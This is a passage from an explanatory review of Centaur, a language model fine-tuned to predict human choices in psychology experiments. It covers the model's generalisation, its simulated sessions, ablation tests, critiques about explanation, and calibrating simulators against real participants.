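| Task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | – | 1.61 |

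The new cover story was for a planning game called the two-step task. In the version Centaur trained on, the player picks one of two spaceships, lands on a planet and asks one of two aliens for treasure. The new version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 60%, compared with 54% for the cognitive model, so what it had learned about the game did not depend on the words of the original story. The change of structure added a third option to the slot-machine game.

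The new domain was logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had excluded from the training data, and the questions were based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Fine-tuning lowered the error from 1.92 to 1.65. But LSAT questions normally have five options, and assigning each an equal probability would give a slightly lower error of 1.61. Centaur may therefore have learned only to be less overconfident than Llama, and not which wrong answers people find tempting. Binz and colleagues also report good predictions in six other unfamiliar experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

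The three studies came out between 2020 and 2022, before Llama 3.1, the language model underlying Centaur, was released in 2024. Llama's training text may therefore have included the papers and their findings. That could explain part of Centaur's lead over the cognitive models, but it doesn't explain the lead over Llama, which was trained on the same text.

### Running a session without a person

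In an open-loop simulation, a researcher gives the model the instructions, samples a choice from the model's probabilities, and adds that choice and its outcome to the transcript. The model then predicts the next choice from this transcript, and these steps repeat until the session ends. Anyone who wants to pilot a new experiment on a simulator has to do this, because there are no human choices yet.

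Binz and colleagues got encouraging results on three tasks. In one, the horizon task, people make four instructed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. Trying the less familiar machine is more worthwhile with six choices left, because people can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur explored about as much as people did and averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. Their statistical test showed that the two averages were within 3 points of each other, which is a generous margin because people's scores have a standard deviation of only 2.9.

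In the two-step task, some people repeat a first choice that led to a reward, others work out which first choice is most likely to lead to the reward again, and others do both. Centaur's simulated players showed the same variety. In the third task, players guessed moves in economic games. Like the original participants, Centaur was much better at guessing the moves of people (64% correct) than those of artificial players with matched statistics (35%).

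But a model that predicts each next choice well can still generate unrealistic sessions. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reversal-learning task. One slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials they swap. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice on 90% of trials. A model that always gives a repeat a probability of 90% will have a log loss of 0.33 nats per choice, far better than the 0.69 for guessing, even though it ignores the rewards. When the person switches machines, the model makes one bad prediction, then favors the new machine because it is given the person's last choice. When it generates a session by itself, it has only its own choices to repeat, so it switches at random and picks the better machine only about half the time.

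A simulator with perfect forecasts would also produce perfect sessions, because the probability of a session is the product of the probabilities of its choices. But a simulator can have a good average error and still forecast badly the choices that matter most, which in this task are the few just after the swap. If its forecasts are 1 nat worse on five such choices out of 100, its average error rises by only 0.05 nats.

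*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) points out that small errors can also build up over a session. If each simulated choice has a 1% chance of being one that no person would make at that point, 63% of 100-choice sessions will contain at least one such choice. The model then continues from a transcript unlike those it trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely.

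Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur through three tasks and compared the patterns in its choices with the ones each task is designed to reveal:

| Task | What people do | What Centaur did on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | Change machines several trials after the swap | Changed only weakly on average, and in some runs not at all |
| Horizon task | Explore more with six free choices than with one, then settle on the better machine | Did not reproduce the difference or the improvement |
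| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Work out a hidden sorting rule and adapt when it changes, with some errors | Stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often |

Centaur's training data included the horizon task and tasks similar to reversal learning, but not card sorting. In reversal learning, Centaur predicted individual choices better than an instruction-following version of Llama did, but Llama's simulated sessions showed a clearer change in behaviour after the rewards were swapped. Fine-tuning a model to predict the next choice can therefore improve the usual prediction score while making simulated behaviour less realistic.

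The evidence has some weaknesses. For reversal learning, the comparison data came from a simple learning model instead of people, although never changing machines would be unusual for either. In the card-sorting test, the specialised model that beat Centaur had trained on 80% of the participants, while Centaur had trained on none. The horizon task results don't necessarily contradict those of Binz and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. A simulator can earn about as much as people on average without improving over the session as they do.

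Centaur is still much more realistic than general-purpose assistants. Rmus and colleagues compared it with 97 people on three short tasks, using measures such as how a player responds to wins and losses. Centaur differed from people by an average Cohen's d of 0.44, compared with 1.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier trained to distinguish people from AI models classified 44% of Centaur's sessions as human, and at most 20% of those from the other models. Each task had at most ten trials, so errors had little time to build up.

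### Whether the model uses the task

One possible reason for the unrealistic sessions is that Centaur mostly continues patterns in past choices and makes little use of information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even without any of that information. On other tasks, it did poorly when they removed the earlier choices.

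Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of these, participants see descriptions of trees and learn which kind grows well in each of two gardens. Liu and Ding tried three changes:

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
| The session without the instructions | 4 of 4 |
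| The session with a false instruction to answer J every time | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of answers | 2 of 4 |

One critique concludes that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as how often a person repeats an answer. But all three changes it tested made Centaur's predictions significantly worse, so Centaur was using some of the information those changes removed. Outperforming the cognitive models is also easy here, because those models could not adapt to a person's habits.

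The false instruction is a questionable test of a model meant to predict people, because the rest of the transcript shows a participant who often presses other keys. A good forecaster should soon conclude that this person isn't following the instruction. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Burr, an outside researcher, says that four tasks are too few to refute the general approach but enough to shift the burden of proof.

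Oh and Gobet ran a more detailed test on 27 experiments with eight of their smaller models. They removed parts of the transcript step by step and calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing was left:

retained information = (guessing error − error with parts removed) / (guessing error − original error)

A value of 1 means that nothing was lost, and 0 means that the model did no better than guessing. The last column shows what each value would mean for a model that scores 0.44 nats on a task with two options:

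| What the model received | Retained information | Error in the example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| No instructions | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Only a list of possible answers as instructions, with stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Only that list and the earlier choices | −0.26 | 0.76 |

Oh and Gobet masked the stimuli and feedback by replacing details with general phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", leaving the format unchanged. This step caused about three quarters of the total loss. If the models needed only the earlier choices, or only the format of the transcript, masking the details would have made their predictions only slightly worse. Past choices alone were enough to reproduce the good predictions on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

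The fine-tuned models also learned when the order of earlier trials matters. Shuffling those trials barely changed the models' forecasts in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent. It changed them considerably in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer.

The values below zero mean that these models did worse than guessing. A well-calibrated forecaster should do no worse than guessing even when it loses all its useful information, so part of the loss probably comes from confident forecasts about text that looks nothing like the models' training data. A model trained only on sequences of choices might do better than −0.26.

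The test also leaves part of Liu and Ding's criticism unanswered, because removing the instructions reduced the models' information by only 16%. Instructions may matter more for the first few choices, before the transcript shows how the task works, and an average over whole sessions would hide this. But an experimenter who changes only the instructions, for example by telling participants that the money is hypothetical, might see too small an effect in the simulated choices.

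The eight models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, while Centaur has 70 billion. All eight lost information in the same order, so Centaur might well do the same, but Oh and Gobet did not run this test on it. They also tested only next-choice predictions, so a model that passes could still produce unrealistic sessions.

### Prediction without explanation

Other critics doubt that even a perfect simulator would reveal much about the mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that prediction is not explanation, which is the main goal of cognitive science. They also found that simple changes to an experiment make Centaur behave very implausibly, because it has none of the basic limits of human cognition. According to O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, Centaur could recall up to 256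 digits in a memory test and respond within a millisecond. Most people can remember about seven digits. A researcher who used Centaur to set the difficulty of a memory experiment could be badly misled.

People usually take longer to respond when they are unsure. Binz and colleagues found that the uncertainty in Centaur's forecasts tracked nearly four million response times better than the uncertainty in the cognitive models' forecasts did. This shows only that Centaur can indicate which choices people will find difficult, not that it has a human limit on speed.

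*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what a theory rules out. No serious theory of memory would allow for people remembering long lists better than short ones, or recalling memories more easily as time passes. The paper argues that Centaur could learn to reproduce such data as well as it reproduces real data, so its success with real data does not explain why human memory works as it does.

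Namazova and colleagues agree that a simulator doesn't explain behaviour, but they don't think it has to. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins without modelling how they fold, yet is extremely useful to scientists. They argue that Centaur's simulated behaviour is not yet realistic enough to be useful in the same way.

A simulator can also help researchers find explanations, by showing where a theory misses behaviour that is predictable. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They proceeded in three steps:

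1. They asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. It proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), this theory scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.
2. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the theory did not. In these cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings.
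3. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new theory scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and it is simple enough to write down and understand.

The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a neural network for this purpose, so Centaur was used instead of a large new dataset. The method works only where the simulator's forecasts are good. Oh and Gobet recommend using their models to estimate noise ceilings in familiar kinds of experiment, but consider this use untested in other kinds.

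### Simulated participants in research

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, had AI agents develop theories using only simulated participants. The task was again to choose between two products, this time with up to five numerical ratings. The agents started with two simple theories and designed experiments to tell them apart. Centaur simulated the participants' choices, and the agents then rewrote the theory that fitted them worse. Over 25 rounds and 50 experiments, they used about 120,000 simulated choices. At the base pay for choices13k, the same number of human answers would have cost about $4,500.

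The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people:

| Theory | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count which product wins on more ratings | 0.161 | 40 points |
| Follow the most reliable rating that differs | 0.110 | 33 points |
| Second theory found with Centaur | 0.034 | 18 points |
| Best theory found with Centaur | 0.021 | 14 points |
| Best theories found with people | 0.018 | 13 points |

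The theories found with people had an advantage, because the agents had derived them from these same ten experiments. Centaur is unlikely to have succeeded by seeing the human results in training, since they came out in 2026, after its release. But the two starting theories were very simple, and the results come from a single run.

An imperfect simulator can be good enough here because the agents use it mainly to decide which theory fits better. Suppose 75% of people would choose one of the products, but the simulator predicts 65%. If one theory predicts 80% and another 40%, the simulator's result is still closer to the better theory's prediction. If they predict 74% and 66%, its result is closer to the worse theory's prediction. Jagadish and colleagues therefore suggest starting with simulated participants and switching to people once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments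 move too far from the simulator's training data. Their own task was close to one Centaur had trained on. It also gave no feedback and its trials were independent, which avoided many of the problems that Namazova and colleagues found.

An economist who wants to know how households will respond to a tax cut needs accurate proportions, and prompted language models tend to give answers that are too similar. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, tested an alternative called decision models. These take a description and a list of options and return a probability for each option, without writing any text. The researchers compared ten of them with eight language models in three settings:

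- In a spending survey, US households said how they would react if their earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. The four leading decision models all matched the spread of answers better than every language model. Most of the language models were further from the human answers than a forecast that gave all seven options the same probability.
- In economic games about sharing, trust and risk, the leading decision models were better at matching the spread of choices, but the language models were better at matching the most common choice.
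- In a field experiment, job applicants chose between a standard office job and one with a different arrangement, such as working from home. As the difference in pay changed, people and the leading decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other, while the language models switched abruptly.

The leading decision models were also about ten times faster than the fastest language model and sometimes more than a hundred times cheaper. Returning probabilities directly seems to be a better way to simulate a population than collecting written answers from an assistant. However, the comparison did not include a language model fine-tuned on human choices, such as Centaur.

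### Calibrating against real people

Newer and larger language models are better at predicting human judgments, but not good enough to use without checking. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 experiments from 100 published papers. For experiments presented as text, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, whereas the average answers of one half of the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's.

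Even the 59% may be too high for a new experiment, because the models may have trained on some of these papers. Binz and colleagues checked whether Llama had memorised the transcripts in Psych-101, but a model could have learned an experiment's main finding from a summary even if its training data didn't include the transcripts. The safest test uses unpublished results, as the choice prediction competitions did.

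It also matters whether people and models get the same task. Centaur reads written versions of experiments, and Orr and colleagues point out that nobody had given those versions to people. Part of any difference between Centaur and people could therefore come from putting the experiments into writing. Wu and colleagues address this by generating the human experiment and the model's prompt from the same file.

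Collecting more simulated answers does not correct a simulator's bias. In *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) proves that with enough training data, a language model's expected squared error approaches the natural variance of people's answers plus the square of the model's bias. Suppose 70% of passengers would pay extra for a direct train, but the simulator predicts 60%. Simulating a million passengers would give a very precise estimate of 60%, which is still 10 percentage points too low. The proof assumes that the training data represent the population of interest, and it covers only average responses, so a researcher still needs real answers to measure the bias.

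The railway could measure the simulator's accuracy by asking 20 people about each of 50 randomly chosen journeys. With true rates around 70%, sampling noise alone would produce a mean squared error of about 0.0105. If the simulator's mean squared error on these journeys is 0.0205, the remaining 0.01 comes from its forecasts, so they typically miss the true rate by 10 percentage points. That is about as accurate as asking 21 people about each journey.

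The calibration takes 1,000 answers, and using the simulator saves that many after about 48 more journeys. The railway can also ask 20 people about a journey and average their result with the simulator's forecast. If the two errors are unrelated, this estimate is about as accurate as one from 41 people.

This holds only for journeys like those in the sample. If the 50 journeys were all in the daytime, the railway would have to ask people about overnight trains before relying on the simulator's forecasts for them. Yang likewise excludes kinds of experiment that have no counterpart in the training data, and uses where mistakes would be dangerous.
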